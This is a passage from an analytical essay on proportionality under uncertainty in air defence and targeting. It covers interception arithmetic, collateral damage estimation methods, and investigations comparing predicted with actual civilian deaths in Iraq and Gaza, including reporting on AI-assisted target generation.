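(1 − *q*) × 3.8 > *q* × 121

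which requires *q* to be below 3.8/124.8, or about 3 per cent.

When an object has a 3 per cent chance of being an airliner, firing at it does almost as much harm as good. If the battery fired at 100 such objects, it would be expected to save about 369 people and kill about 363. If deaths caused by firing count three times as much as deaths caused by the drone, the limit falls to about 0.5 per cent.

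Reaching 97 per cent certainty is also harder than it sounds. Suppose 500 airliners and 10 drones pass within range in a week, and the software recognises 99 per cent of the drones but mistakes one airliner in 100 for a drone. It will raise about 10 correct alarms and 5 false ones, so about a third of its alarms will be for airliners. To bring that share below 3 per cent, it would have to mistake no more than about one airliner in 1,600 for a drone. The crew could reach 97 per cent certainty with less accurate software if they also had flight schedules and transponder signals, or if the authorities closed the airspace to civilian traffic.

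### Why expected deaths may be the wrong comparison

The calculation above uses expected harms and benefits in place of known ones. Tomlin (2019), in *Subjective proportionality*, calls this the natural answer to uncertainty. Real defenders never know exactly what threat they face or what their options are, though philosophers often assume they do, so it seems sensible for them to compare the harm they expect to do with the good they expect to achieve. Hurka applies similar reasoning to whole wars in *Proportionality and Necessity*. He thinks a war with little chance of success is disproportionate because its destruction is too great for its expected benefits.

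Tomlin argues that this comparison is flawed and begins to develop a more sophisticated account. A hypothetical case shows one problem the comparison can cause. One of 20 people in a room is about to set off a bomb elsewhere that will kill 200. A police marksman has time for one shot but doesn't know which person is the bomber. If he shoots someone at random, he has a 1 in 20 chance of stopping the bomb, so he can expect to save 10 people and cause 0.95 innocent deaths. That is better than ten to one, twice the ratio that Rodin takes from the trolley problem.

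Many people would still think he should not shoot. The usual argument for killing an innocent person as the lesser evil is that saving others requires the death. Here, an innocent death never saves anyone, because the marksman saves the 200 people only if he hits the bomber, in which case he kills nobody innocent. The lives saved make up for an innocent death only when the possible outcomes are averaged.

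A woman killed by debris dies because the battery stopped a real drone, but if the battery mistakes an airliner for a drone, the passengers die without anyone being saved. A count of expected deaths does not reflect this difference. Someone who accepts a five-to-one ratio for debris might therefore want a much better ratio before risking an airliner.

A consequentialist would reply that the marksman's uncertainty is part of his situation, and that refusing to shoot gives up nine lives on average to avoid a particular kind of mistake. If police faced the same situation hundreds of times, always shooting would save far more people than it killed. This argument is serious when the probabilities are reliable, as they are in the invented room.

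A rule forbidding every act that might turn out to be disproportionate would also be too strict. McMahan's victim may not kill a man to prevent a vicious pinch, but most people would let her push him away, even with a one in a million chance that he would fall and die. Under the strict rule she could hardly defend herself at all, because almost any use of force has some chance of killing.

A better rule would have to allow the push without automatically allowing the marksman's shot. It might take into account how wrong the act would be in each possible situation and how likely each situation is, and limit how far a large benefit in one can make up for a serious wrong in another. For the battery, such a rule would set the maximum acceptable risk of hitting an airliner below 3 per cent, though how far below would depend on the details. Tomlin's book *Violence in Proportion* (2025) returns to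 uncertainty and to the related problem of whether and when someone should continue a course of conduct that is already disproportionate. The same problem arises for a battery if, by the middle of the night, debris has killed more people than expected and drones are still arriving.

### Waiting for a better look

The comparison so far has been between firing and holding fire. A crew can often also wait, and necessity requires them to consider it.

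Lazar works out what necessity demands when defensive options differ in how likely they are to succeed. Suppose a defender can either shoot an attacker dead, with a 0.9 chance of saving himself, or disarm her and break one of her ribs, with a 0.5 chance. If he must always use the least harmful means with any chance of success, he would have to disarm her even if his chance were only 0.1. If he may always maximise his chances, he could kill her even if disarming her had a 0.85 chance of success, ending her life for an extra 0.05 chance of saving his own. Setting a minimum chance of success does not help much, because the same problem arises for options just above and just below the minimum.

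Lazar compares a defensive act with each less harmful option. He asks whether the extra protection the act gives the potential victims justifies its extra risk of morally weighted harm. The act is necessary if a reasonable person with the defender's evidence would judge that the extra risk is justified in every comparison.

Lazar illustrates the necessity requirement with units of harm. One option inflicts 10 units and averts 10, while another inflicts 15 and averts 14. The second is unnecessary because it inflicts five more units than the first to avert only four more.

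For the battery, this can rule out a launch that a simple comparison with holding fire would allow. Suppose the chance that the target is an airliner is 2 per cent, below the 3 per cent limit. Waiting ten seconds would let the crew rule out an airliner but reduce the interceptor's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.7.

| | Fire at once | Wait, then fire if it is a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved if it is a drone | 3.8 | 3.2 |
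| Expected deaths if it is an airliner | 121 | 0 |
| Net lives saved at a 2 per cent chance of an airliner | 1.3 | 3.1 |

Firing at once would prevent about 0.6 more expected deaths in the apartment block than waiting would. But it would add about 2.4 expected deaths among people who might be on an airliner, so firing at once is unnecessary. Waiting would be worthwhile even if it cut the interceptor's chance of success to 0.4.

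If the crew have no time to wait, firing at once could be necessary on the same evidence. How certain they must be therefore depends partly on how quickly they could get more evidence. This also gives armed forces a reason to buy longer-range radar and a second source of identification, because a city's defenders have more time to become surer about objects they detect earlier.

In Lazar's account, an act that passes the necessity test is also proportionate, as long as the defender has at least one proportionate option. This is because the test includes a comparison with doing nothing, which a disproportionate act fails. Software that compared every pair of options by morally weighted risk would therefore test both requirements at once, though someone would still have to supply the weights.

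### Who bears the doubt

The law has separate rules for doubt about what a target is and doubt about whether the harm to civilians is excessive. Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when they are unsure whether the person is one. Article 52(3) has a similar presumption for objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools.

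These rules, read literally, would forbid an attack whenever there was any doubt. Schmitt and Schauss, both military lawyers, reject that reading in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019) because states have never fought that way. Their examples show how often doubt arises. A man digging beside a road may or may not be burying a bomb. An armed man walking towards an insurgent camp may belong to the group, or he may carry a weapon because the area is lawless.

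They also reject a fixed threshold. In their view, the certainty an attacker needs depends on the whole situation, and each decision must balance humanitarian considerations against military necessity. They use formulas to show how the variables affect one another, but warn against applying them mechanically. They leave it to a "reasonable" commander to judge when there is enough certainty.

This is hard to build into a machine, which will fire at some level of certainty whether or not anyone has chosen that level carefully. But the arithmetic supports their claim that the level should vary. If the suspected drone is heading for an empty field, a crew has no reason to accept even a tiny risk of hitting an airliner. If it may carry a warhead that would kill 1,000 people instead of 10, firing saves 479 expected lives, and the highest acceptable chance that the object is an airliner rises from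 3 per cent to about 80 per cent. If only expected deaths count, the battery should then shoot the object down even if it is probably an airliner.

Few people would accept that without far better evidence of the warhead. A flexible standard can become very permissive if the defender only has to suggest that the stakes are high, and civilians then bear most of the risk that the defender is wrong. The US Department of Defense's law of war manual, which Schmitt and Schauss quote, is somewhat permissive in this way. It states that the importance of winning often justifies acting on information that would be too limited outside war.

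A defender may also be unsure whether the harm would be excessive. The international lawyer Yoram Dinstein takes "excessive" to mean clearly excessive, so on his reading the rule forbids an attack only when the disproportion is not in doubt. Haque holds nearly the opposite view, that combatants should refrain unless an attack is clearly proportionate. Chapa notes that Haque also expects combatants to predict the harm their attack will prevent and considers this a basic skill of command. For Haque, therefore, an attack needs a positive case based on the harm it would prevent, even if nobody can show that it is excessive.

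These standards set very different limits for the battery. Suppose any net saving of lives would make a launch proportionate, and the crew's best estimate of the chance of an airliner could be too high or too low by a factor of three. If they simply used that estimate to count expected deaths, the limit would be 3 per cent. Under Haque's rule, they could fire only if their estimate was below about 1 per cent, because the true figure might be three times higher. Under Dinstein's reading, the launch would be forbidden only if their estimate was above about 9 per cent, because below that the true figure might be under 3 per cent.

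If the crew's estimates are right on average, Haque's rule leads to more deaths than firing would when an object has a 1 to 3 per cent chance of being an airliner. Holding fire on 100 objects with a 2 per cent chance would be expected to result in about 130 more deaths than firing at them. Between 3 and 9 per cent, Dinstein's reading leads to more deaths than holding fire would. Firing at 100 objects with a 9 per cent chance would be expected to save about 346 people and kill about 1,089.

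Dinstein's rule therefore leads to larger losses in this example, because an airliner carries many more people than the drone would kill. Where the stakes are reversed, as with the 1,000-person warhead, Haque's rule could lead to larger losses. His rule also has an unusual effect in air defence, because holding fire endangers other civilians, in this case the people in the apartment block. When a commander calls off an attack on an enemy depot, the military loss usually falls on her own side. Haque's rule still makes sense to someone who thinks killing passengers is worse than failing to save residents, but a consequentialist would see no reason to resolve the doubt in favour of either group.

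Dinstein's standard is easier to defend in a criminal trial. An article in the legal magazine JUSTICE describes a test from the lawyer Geert-Jan Knoops, under which a court would ask whether the harm was "clearly excessive" compared with the expected advantage and require proof of criminal intent, not just negligence. Courts have good reason to give defendants the benefit of the doubt, but a rule about whom to punish is a poor guide to how much risk a commander should impose on passengers when deciding whether to fire. Armed forces could configure a battery to follow Haque's rule and still prosecute its commander only under Knoops's test.

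### Threats that are further off

People who defend themselves usually have to wait until an attack is imminent, meaning that it is about to cause harm. An attack by a drone already over the city is imminent, unlike one by drones that an enemy may be assembling in a warehouse for next month. Philosophers disagree about whether imminence matters in itself.

In a note on targeted killing, Vallentyne accepts that it can be permissible to kill someone to prevent an unjust attack that is unlikely and far in the future. Whether it is permissible depends on the harm the attack would do multiplied by its probability, so a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone will kill 10,000 people counts the same as the certainty that he will kill 10. Vallentyne admits that this view is far more controversial than allowing force against an imminent attack by someone who is fully responsible for it.

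Writers usually support the requirement by showing that force can be necessary before a threat is imminent. Suppose a kidnapper plans to kill his captive next week, and she can overpower him only tonight. She should not have to wait until he is about to kill her. Imminence seems to matter in ordinary cases because when an attack is still far off, the defender can usually prevent it some other way and will get more evidence in the meantime. The captive has no other way to prevent the attack, and she can't expect more evidence before her chance passes.

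That argument does not support striking the warehouse. Suppose analysts think there is a 1 per cent chance that the enemy will use it for an attack, and that such an attack would kill 5,000 people. Destroying the warehouse would then save 50 lives in expectation, and might kill 10 workers. If the chance is actually 0.1 per cent, the strike would save only 5. A battery's crew can check their estimates against hundreds of earlier radar tracks, but the analysts may never have seen a comparable warehouse, and they would have great difficulty telling a 1 per cent chance from a 0.1 per cent one. There is also no limit to how many deaths they can imagine. An analyst who supposes 50,000 deaths can justify the strike even at 0.1 per cent.

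One example, which Chapa recounts, is the American missile strikes of August 1998. After al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies, President Clinton approved strikes on a suspected meeting of its leaders in Afghanistan and on a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that officials suspected of developing nerve gas. Osama bin Laden was not at the meeting, and people still dispute whether the plant was linked to chemical weapons. Clinton dropped a third target, a tannery that bin Laden owned, because hitting it would have killed uninvolved people without hurting him much.

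Chapa points out that killing bin Laden in 1998 might have prevented the attacks of September 2001 and the war in Afghanistan, in which case the good would surely have outweighed the harm. That judgement relies on hindsight. Nobody in 1998 had evidence of those particular attacks, so a commander could not have used them to justify the strike beforehand. The Sudanese plant is the more useful warning, because the danger of nerve gas was so great that even weak evidence could seem to be enough. Nobody suspected a comparable danger at the tannery, and the civilian deaths were decisive.

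One response is to ignore threats below some minimum probability, as a participant in the ICRC's meeting suggested for military advantage. That would stop an analyst from justifying a strike against a very unlikely threat by assuming a large enough death toll. But a minimum can fail when there are many small risks at once. If 100 unidentified objects approach a city and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being armed, the chance that at least one is armed is 63 per cent. A battery that ignored every object with less than a 2 per cent chance of being armed would ignore them all. The minimum would have to apply to the raid as a whole, and the battery could still be right to hold its fire if it cannot tell which object is armed.

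Requiring the probability to come from a record of similar cases would suit machines better. A battery that fires only at objects already in the air usually has such a record. An AI model that recommends strikes on launch sites or warehouses often would not, but it could still produce a precise probability and a large number of expected deaths. Commanders could reject any figure that had not been tested against past cases. But a defender would then have no usable estimate for the first attack of a new kind, when waiting for a record might do the most harm.

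## How casualties are estimated before an attack

US forces predict civilian casualties with a procedure called collateral damage estimation. The latest public version is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which updates an earlier instruction of the same title (2009). US commands now use a classified successor, according to Defense Daily, so some details may have changed. France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), presents its own method as a tool to support decisions rather than a restrictive framework.

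### Five levels of analysis

Analysts draw a hazard area around the target and look for civilians and civilian buildings inside it. If they find none, they rate the risk "low" and stop. Otherwise they move to the next level, which usually sets tighter limits on the weapon in return for a smaller hazard area.

1. **Check the target.** Analysts confirm that someone has identified it and that the rules of engagement allow an attack. They ask whether civilians also use it, and whether hitting it could release toxic chemicals or cause a flood. The first hazard area is large enough for almost any non-nuclear weapon in the US arsenal. If the imagery is more than 90 days old, they must tell the commander about the added risk.
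2. **Allow only precision-guided weapons.** Analysts use one radius for single warheads and another for cluster weapons.
3. **Choose a warhead and fuse.** A bomb that explodes on the surface throws fragments a long way. With a delayed fuse it buries itself first, so the ground absorbs the fragments, although the crater throws out debris.
4. **Refine the analysis for people indoors.** Guided bombs must normally explode underground or inside the target building, and analysts compare the blast with the strength of the buildings nearby. They can also recommend a direction of approach, because most fragments fly forward.
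5. **Estimate the casualties.** Analysts do this if civilians are still inside the hazard area, and always when civilians also use the target.

At the first three levels, the edge of the hazard area is where a person standing in the open has less than a 10 per cent chance of a wound that needs treatment at a medical facility. At the fourth, it is where the blast would do less than 1 per cent structural damage to a building.

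The radius also allows for inaccuracy. If 90 per cent of bombs land within 6 metres of the aiming point, and 90 per cent of target locations are correct to within 8 metres, the combined error is √(6² + 8²) = 10 metres. Analysts add this to the warhead's reach, and the published radii are rounded up.

An attack rated "low" risk can still hurt people. If 50 people were queuing just outside the line, each with a 5 per cent chance of a serious wound, the attack would be expected to seriously wound two or three of them. The analysts would still rate the risk as low and never produce a casualty figure.

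### A worked estimate

At the fifth level, analysts use this formula for each building or outdoor area:

casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is the share of people in the affected area whom analysts expect to be killed or injured. For people indoors, it is 1.0 if any part of the building is in the inner half of the hazard radius, and 0.25 if the building is only in the outer half. For people outdoors, such as in a market, it is always 1.0.

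The population table in the public version is blank, so the densities below are invented. A four-storey apartment block measuring 100 feet by 50 has 20,000 square feet of floor space, a quarter of which is in the hazard area. Half of a 4,000-square-foot school is also in the hazard area. The affected parts of both buildings are in the outer half of that area.

| | Apartment block | School | Total, rounded up |
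|---|---|---|---|
| Affected area (square feet) | 5,000 | 2,000 | |
| People per 1,000 square feet, day | 2 | 20 | |
| People per 1,000 square feet, night | 6 | 0 | |
| Casualties by day | 2.5 | 10 | 13 |
| Casualties by night | 7.5 | 0 | 8 |

Attacking at night would reduce the estimate by five. Analysts also make a separate estimate for special events, such as a religious festival.

The 8 casualties include the injured as well as the dead, so calculating expected deaths also requires an estimate of how many of the 8 would die.

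### What the casualty cut-off is for

A casualty cut-off is the number of predicted casualties above which a strike needs higher approval. The president or the defence secretary can set it in the rules of engagement for an operation. If neither does, the commander responsible for the region may. With a cut-off of 10, the strike beside the school would be rated low risk and restricted to "night attack only". If every estimate were above 10, the decision would go to the defence secretary or the president, unless they had delegated it.

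Cut-offs became common during the war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Defense Daily reports that a strike commander whose casualty estimate exceeded the cut-off had to appeal to a superior, such as the head of the air operations centre. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reports that the US military came to tolerate more civilian casualties as it increased pressure on the group's strongholds.

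The Pentagon removed numerical cut-offs for civilian casualties from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, told Defense Daily that a cut-off forces commanders to discuss what level of casualties is acceptable. The Pentagon replied that its estimation process is rigorous and that it regularly updates the method with data on weapons and strikes. This reply addressed the accuracy of the estimates, but not Holewinski's concern that nobody would have to decide how many casualties were too many.

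A cut-off takes no account of what a particular attack would achieve, so it can't determine whether the attack is proportionate. Suppose the cut-off is 10 predicted casualties. Bombing an abandoned checkpoint would be excessive even with 8, while destroying a launcher that is about to fire on a city might be proportionate with 12. The Joint Chiefs tell commanders to ask both whether the harm is excessive and whether a higher authority must decide.

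Software that only compared a casualty estimate with a cut-off would not assess whether the casualties were excessive. Zając's ceilings take this into account because a commander sets each one after considering the target's military value.

### Which inputs drive the error

The effects of a warhead are the best-understood part of the estimate. Engineers can explode one on a test range and measure the blast and fragments, and the Joint Chiefs combine such tests with combat observations and computer models. Some uncertainty remains because the standard radii assume rolling ground and soft soil, and fragments can travel much further over flat, open land. If analysts do not know how a nearby building was constructed, they use an average.

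Analysts know much less about who is inside a building. The density tables give typical population densities for a kind of building in a region, such as a hospital or a lower-class village house. The Joint Chiefs of Staff admit that "no precise means exists to predict noncombatant demographics" and tell analysts never to present the result as a precise casualty count.

For the apartment block, the night estimate would rise from 7.5 to 9 if the hazard area covered 30 per cent of the building instead of 25. It would rise to 22.5 if displaced relatives had moved in and tripled the number of residents, and fall to zero if everyone had fled. The tables start from the maximum number of people normally found in each kind of building, which should make the estimates too high on an ordinary day. That margin could disappear when people crowd into a basement to shelter.

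The casualty factor can also cause large errors. If a corner of the block were in the inner half of the radius, the factor would jump from 0.25 to 1.0 and the night estimate would reach 30. Engineers could replace this simplified jump with a gradual scale, but they cannot learn from warhead tests how many people are at home.

A single figure also leaves out the range of possible results. Suppose a building is empty three nights in four, but on the fourth night 32 people sleep there, and a strike would kill or injure them all. The average is 8, which is below a cut-off of 10, but one strike in four would cause more than three times the permitted number. *Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices* (2024) discusses how an autonomous device should include such uncertainty when it compares harm with military advantage. The commander should at least see that 32 casualties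 are possible.

### What the estimate leaves out

The casualty formula assumes that the attackers have identified the target correctly. The Joint Chiefs note that most incidents of civilian harm result from misidentification. Suppose analysts predict no casualties around a truck, but there is a 10 per cent chance that it is carrying a family of five. The worksheet then lists zero expected civilian deaths when the correct figure is 0.5.

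Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account based on technology already in use, describes how attackers could mistake a civilian for a combatant. Software scores a man called Christo seven out of ten for how likely he is to belong to the opposing army, based partly on his social media contacts and phone calls. An analyst has three minutes to check the evidence and approves the result without reading all of it. If Christo is a civilian, any estimate of civilian casualties will omit him because the attackers have counted him as a target.

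Analysts assume that guidance systems and fuses will work. If one bomb in 50 went astray and caused 20 casualties, that would add an average of 0.4 casualties per bomb. Analysts also exclude secondary explosions, such as those from ammunition or fuel stored at the target, because nobody can predict them consistently.

Analysts count a crowd if they have reason to expect one, but not a car that happens to drive past. The worksheet has no entry for neighbours who run to help and are caught by a second strike or a collapsing wall.

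Specialist agencies add estimates for toxic clouds and floods. Civilian power lines also receive some protection, but the casualty formula does not count people who die later because a hospital has lost electricity or a town has no clean water.

Deaths from the loss of power and water could outnumber the immediate ones. Suppose a strike cuts off both to 200,000 people for ten days. About four of them would normally die each day, or 40 over the ten days. A 5 per cent rise in the death rate would add two deaths, and a 50 per cent rise would add 20. The increase depends on how quickly engineers restore the supply and whether hospitals have fuel for their generators, and analysts can't learn either from a blast radius.

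Zając suggests giving an autonomous weapon a database of essential infrastructure and restricting attacks on or near it. This is practical because power stations and waterworks have fixed locations. The weapon could avoid many later deaths without predicting their number, but commanders would still need a prediction to decide whether to override the restriction.

Defenders have to count the later deaths that could result from intercepting a drone and from letting it through. Debris from an interception can damage a substation, while a drone that gets through may destroy the power station it was aimed at. Software that counted only people near the point of impact would give little weight to protecting a power station with few staff.

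### Estimating the harm from an interception

The published method offers little direct help to an air-defence crew. Its warhead tables cover weapons fired at the ground and have no category for interceptors. It also doesn't limit a commander's right of self-defence, so a crew under attack could fire without finishing an estimate. For urgent strikes, aircrew or ground observers can make a quick verbal estimate, which the Joint Chiefs call a "degraded mode" with more risk. A crew facing a fast missile may not have time to make even a verbal estimate.

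A bomber's crew knows roughly where its weapon will explode. In an interception, the point where the interceptor meets the incoming warhead may change until the last seconds, and the height, speed and wind then determine where the debris falls. The warhead may explode in the air, or survive and explode on the ground.

The earlier drone example assumed that each launch kills an average of one person on the ground. The following numbers, also invented, would produce that figure. An interception scatters 200 dangerous fragments, and each kills anyone in the half square metre around where it lands. With 2,000 people outdoors per square kilometre, or 0.002 per square metre, the fragments kill 200 × 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.2 people on average. In 8 launches out of 100, the warhead also falls intact and kills ten people, which adds 0.8 to the average.

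If sirens sent nine out of ten people indoors, deaths from fragments would fall from 0.2 to 0.02, assuming roofs stopped the fragments. But if the warhead survived twice as often, total deaths would rise from 1 to 1.8. In this example, the crew would gain more from knowing whether an interceptor destroys warheads than from a better map of the fragments.

Much of this work can be done before an attack. Engineers could calculate where debris would fall from many possible interception points and combine the results with population maps for different hours. The battery would then look up an estimate instead of having to calculate one in seconds. These estimates would be least reliable for a new type of drone, or on a night when thousands of people were outside.

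### The number saved

A defender also has to estimate how many people would die without the interception. In the earlier example of a drone heading for an apartment block, firing saved 4.8 people on average. After the launch, investigators can look for people killed by debris, but they cannot count the people saved because they cannot tell from the wreckage whether the drone would have hit the block.

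Deaths from drones that get through are some evidence of how many people the intercepted drones would have killed, but they can be misleading. Suppose 60 drones are heading for apartment blocks and 40 for empty fields. The battery fires only at the 60 and stops 48 of them. The other 12 kill ten people each and the 40 kill nobody, so the 52 drones that landed killed an average of 2.3 people each. Applying that average to the 48 intercepted drones would give an estimate of about 111 people saved, when the battery had saved 480.

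It would be better to use only the 12 drones that the battery fired at and missed. They give the right answer in this case, but missed drones may differ from the ones the battery hit. If the missed drones were faster and carried larger warheads, for example, using them would overstate how many people the battery saved.

Crews can test part of the estimate by comparing where the software expected drones that interceptors missed to land with where they came down. This works better for a ballistic missile, which mostly follows a predictable path once its engine stops, than for a drone that can turn. Even with perfect tracking, nobody could observe how many people an intercepted weapon would have killed, so software could overstate the number saved for years without anyone noticing. An error in the estimated harm from debris may become obvious after a few launches.

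### What machine learning can improve

Better estimates of occupancy would probably help most. A trained model could combine recent imagery with phone signals or electricity use to estimate how many people are in a particular building on a given night, instead of relying on a typical figure for that kind of building. The army in Airwars' story already tracks phones to log dozens of daily visits to a disused community centre. It uses the data to look for enemies, but the same records could help count civilians. They would miss children without phones, and they might fail altogether when the network was down.

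Models could also improve predictions of structural collapse. Analysts take a long time to identify how every nearby building is constructed, and software could do it faster from photographs. Engineers could then train a model on simulated explosions and test it against real ones. The model could replace the two fixed casualty factors with a probability of death for people on each floor.

Both kinds of model need records of what happened after earlier strikes. A person quoted by Defense Daily argued that checking for systematic errors could correct underestimates and also remove false concerns that stop commanders from acting. Someone has to collect those records, but Finkelstein (2025) reported in *The Pentagon is About to Make a Big Mistake on Civilian Harm* that the Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm and the centre that supports it had been marked for elimination. The Intercept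 (2025) was told the following month that staff working on civilian harm at commands around the world would move to other roles, although Central Command said its own team would continue.

More data would not reveal how many people each successful interception saved. A model can estimate that number from similar drones, but there is no recorded answer to train or correct it against. It also cannot learn from casualty records how many deaths from debris are acceptable for each life saved. If its designers train it on commanders' past decisions, it will learn the ratios those commanders accepted, including any that were too high.

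## How casualty estimates have compared with deaths on the ground

Checking a casualty estimate means comparing it with a count of the people who died. Armed forces rarely publish their estimates, and they often count the dead from the air. The best evidence comes from the US-led campaign against Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria, because reporters went to the bombed towns and later obtained part of the Pentagon's files.

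### Iraq, counted from the ground

Khan and Gopal (2017), in *The Uncounted*, chose three areas of northern Iraq that ISIS had held: the town centres of Shura and Qaiyara, and the crowded Aden district of eastern Mosul. They visited all 103 sites that aircraft had hit while ISIS was in control, interviewed witnesses, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and traces of fighters, and compared satellite images from before and after. They found that one strike in five had killed a civilian. By the coalition's own figures, 89 of its more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or one in 157, had killed a civilian.

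In downtown Qaiyara, 13 of 40 strikes killed a total of 43 civilians. The coalition acknowledged one death in or near the town, and the Iraqi air force acknowledged none.

Some of the bombs were probably Iraqi, which could make the survey unfair to the coalition. US Air Force analysts compared the 103 sites with the coalition's log and found a recorded strike within 50 metres of 30 sites. Six of those 30 strikes had killed at least 21 civilians, which is again one in five. If we treat the 30 as a random sample, the true rate could be between about 10 and 37 per cent, and even 10 per cent is about 15 times the official rate.

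The comparison with the official rate is still a little unfair, because the survey covered only built-up areas, while the 14,000 strikes were spread across Iraq and presumably included many on fighters in open country. But the survey also left out western Mosul, which may have had the most civilian deaths of the war, and every strike after December 2016, when more ground commanders gained the power to call in aircraft.

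A more basic problem with the coalition's count was that it relied on an incomplete log of strikes. The coalition usually rejected an allegation when the log showed no strike at that place and time. For example, analysts told the reporters that the coalition was unlikely to have bombed Qaiyara's water plant because the nearest recorded strike was 600 metres away, even though the coalition had posted a video of a direct hit on the plant.

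Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who had commanded the coalition, wrote two months before the survey appeared that the coalition's critics often relied on scant information from questionable sources. That is a reasonable complaint about totals compiled abroad from social media, but it applies much less to researchers who had visited the ruins.

ISIS fighters were hiding among civilians in about a third of the deadly strikes. In about half, Khan and Gopal could find no ISIS target nearby. An informant had reported a mortar under some trees at the edge of Qaiyara. ISIS had moved it by the time the coalition dropped its bombs, which killed five members of one family. In Mosul, the coalition bombed the homes of Basim Razzo and his brother, killing four people, and posted a video in which it called the houses a car-bomb factory. The coalition counted the four as ISIS until the reporters raised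 the case.

### The Pentagon's own files

Khan later obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 military assessments of reported civilian casualties through information requests and lawsuits. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints her December 2021 New York Times article about them. Reviewers had judged 216 of the reports credible, meaning that the strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. They visited the site in one of the 1,311 cases and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two.

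For a few strikes, we can put what the planners expected beside what people found afterwards.

| Strike | Civilian deaths expected | Civilian deaths found |
|---|---|---|
| Car-bomb factory, Hawija, June 2015 | 0 | Up to 70, according to a military investigation |
| Three "staging areas", Tokhar, July 2016 | None, as planners believed no civilians were there | 7 to 24, according to the task force; more than 120, according to Khan |
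| House in the Zerai district, Mosul, January 2017 | 0 | 0 in the first assessment; 16, according to Khan |

At Hawija, the nearest structure that concerned the planners was a shed. They did not know that displaced families were squatting around the factory, and the bombs set off an explosion whose shock wave travelled more than 750 feet. At Tokhar, about 200 villagers had been spending every night in four houses away from the front. The task force mistook them for fighters preparing an attack and reported killing 85 fighters. In Zerai, the first assessment relied on 82 seconds of video, and the Pentagon did not acknowledge the casualties there until 2020.

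Khan and her colleagues also visited the sites of 60 credible incidents and about three dozen others. The causes they found differed from those in the files.

| Cause | In the Pentagon's files | At the sites visited |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers mistook civilians for fighters | 4% of cases | 17% of cases, with nearly a third of deaths and injuries |
| Attackers did not notice civilians | About 20% of cases | 37% of cases, with nearly three-quarters of deaths and injuries |
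| The strike set off other explosives | Nearly a third of deaths and injuries | Half of deaths and injuries |

The shares overlap because a strike can go wrong in several ways at once.

A much more common cause in the files was someone entering the target area after the weapon was on its way. This happened in over half of the credible cases, but those cases accounted for only a tenth of the acknowledged casualties. Video of a target can show a man pushing a cart into view, but not a family asleep under a roof. A force that reviews its strikes mainly by video will therefore tend to find the mistakes visible on camera, and may conclude that its main problem is bad luck in the last few seconds before impact.

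The files are also incomplete because they cover only strikes that somebody reported, and Khan received fewer than half of the files. Her death toll roughly matched the military's where the military took its figure from an outside investigation on the ground, but elsewhere she found nearly twice as many deaths. Witnesses may have reasons to describe a dead fighter as a civilian, but she checked names against death certificates, identity papers and hospital records. She also left out the wives and children of ISIS fighters because their details were hard to verify.

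Captain Bill Urban, a spokesman for US Central Command, replied that mistakes happen even with the best technology and that investigators may be unable to reach a site in hostile territory. Lack of access explains why nobody visited during the fighting, but investigators also stayed away from towns that reporters could reach soon after ISIS had left.

### Gaza

There is no comparable survey of Israeli strikes in Gaza. Most of what outsiders know about the estimates comes from Israeli officers who spoke anonymously.

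The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for "Lavender" (2024), an article in +972 Magazine. They said Lavender is software that rates how likely people in Gaza are to belong to the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and that at one stage it marked as many as 37,000 men. Staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. The officers said that after this check they often spent around 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

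Aircraft frequently bombed these men at home. To estimate how many other people would die, a second program took the number who had lived in the house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents thought to have left. If ten people had lived there and half the neighbourhood was thought to have left, the program counted five. According to the officers, nobody watched the house to check the estimate, because that took time. They said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant and, on several occasions, more than 100 for a senior commander.

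A separate New York Times investigation, "Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians" (2024), drew on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It described an order of 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike, and found that the military often estimated how many people were in a building from phone use across the whole neighbourhood.

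The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. It acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October, but maintained that its forces followed the law. In a 2023 lecture, the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had described using machine learning to find Hamas members in 2021.

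The military has confirmed that it loosened its rules and that the database exists. The limit of about 20 civilians has fairly good support because two investigations found it. The 20-second checks and the 90 per cent figure come from Abraham's sources.

The staff who checked the names presumably used the army's own intelligence. If so, even if that figure is accurate, it measures how often the software agreed with analysts, who can also be wrong. Ten per cent of 37,000 would be 3,700 people.

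Underestimating how many people are in a house can add more civilian deaths than misidentifying the target. Suppose an army bombs 100 men at home and expects each strike to kill five other people, for a total of 500 civilian deaths. If ten of the men are not fighters, the total rises to 510, and 60 of those people die for no military gain. If relatives have also moved in and each strike kills 15 others instead of five, the total is 1,510. One officer told Abraham about a bombed house where several families had been hiding without the army's knowledge.

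The officers also said that the army stopped checking, after strikes on junior targets, whether the man had died or how many others had died with him. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the program's estimates with the deaths that followed, and the army may not have the records to make one.

McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard reviewed Gaza and five other conflicts for the Norwegian Refugee Council in *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (2026). They concluded that AI-assisted systems now produce targets faster than people can validate them, which matches the officers' account of their own work.

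### The port at Ras Isa

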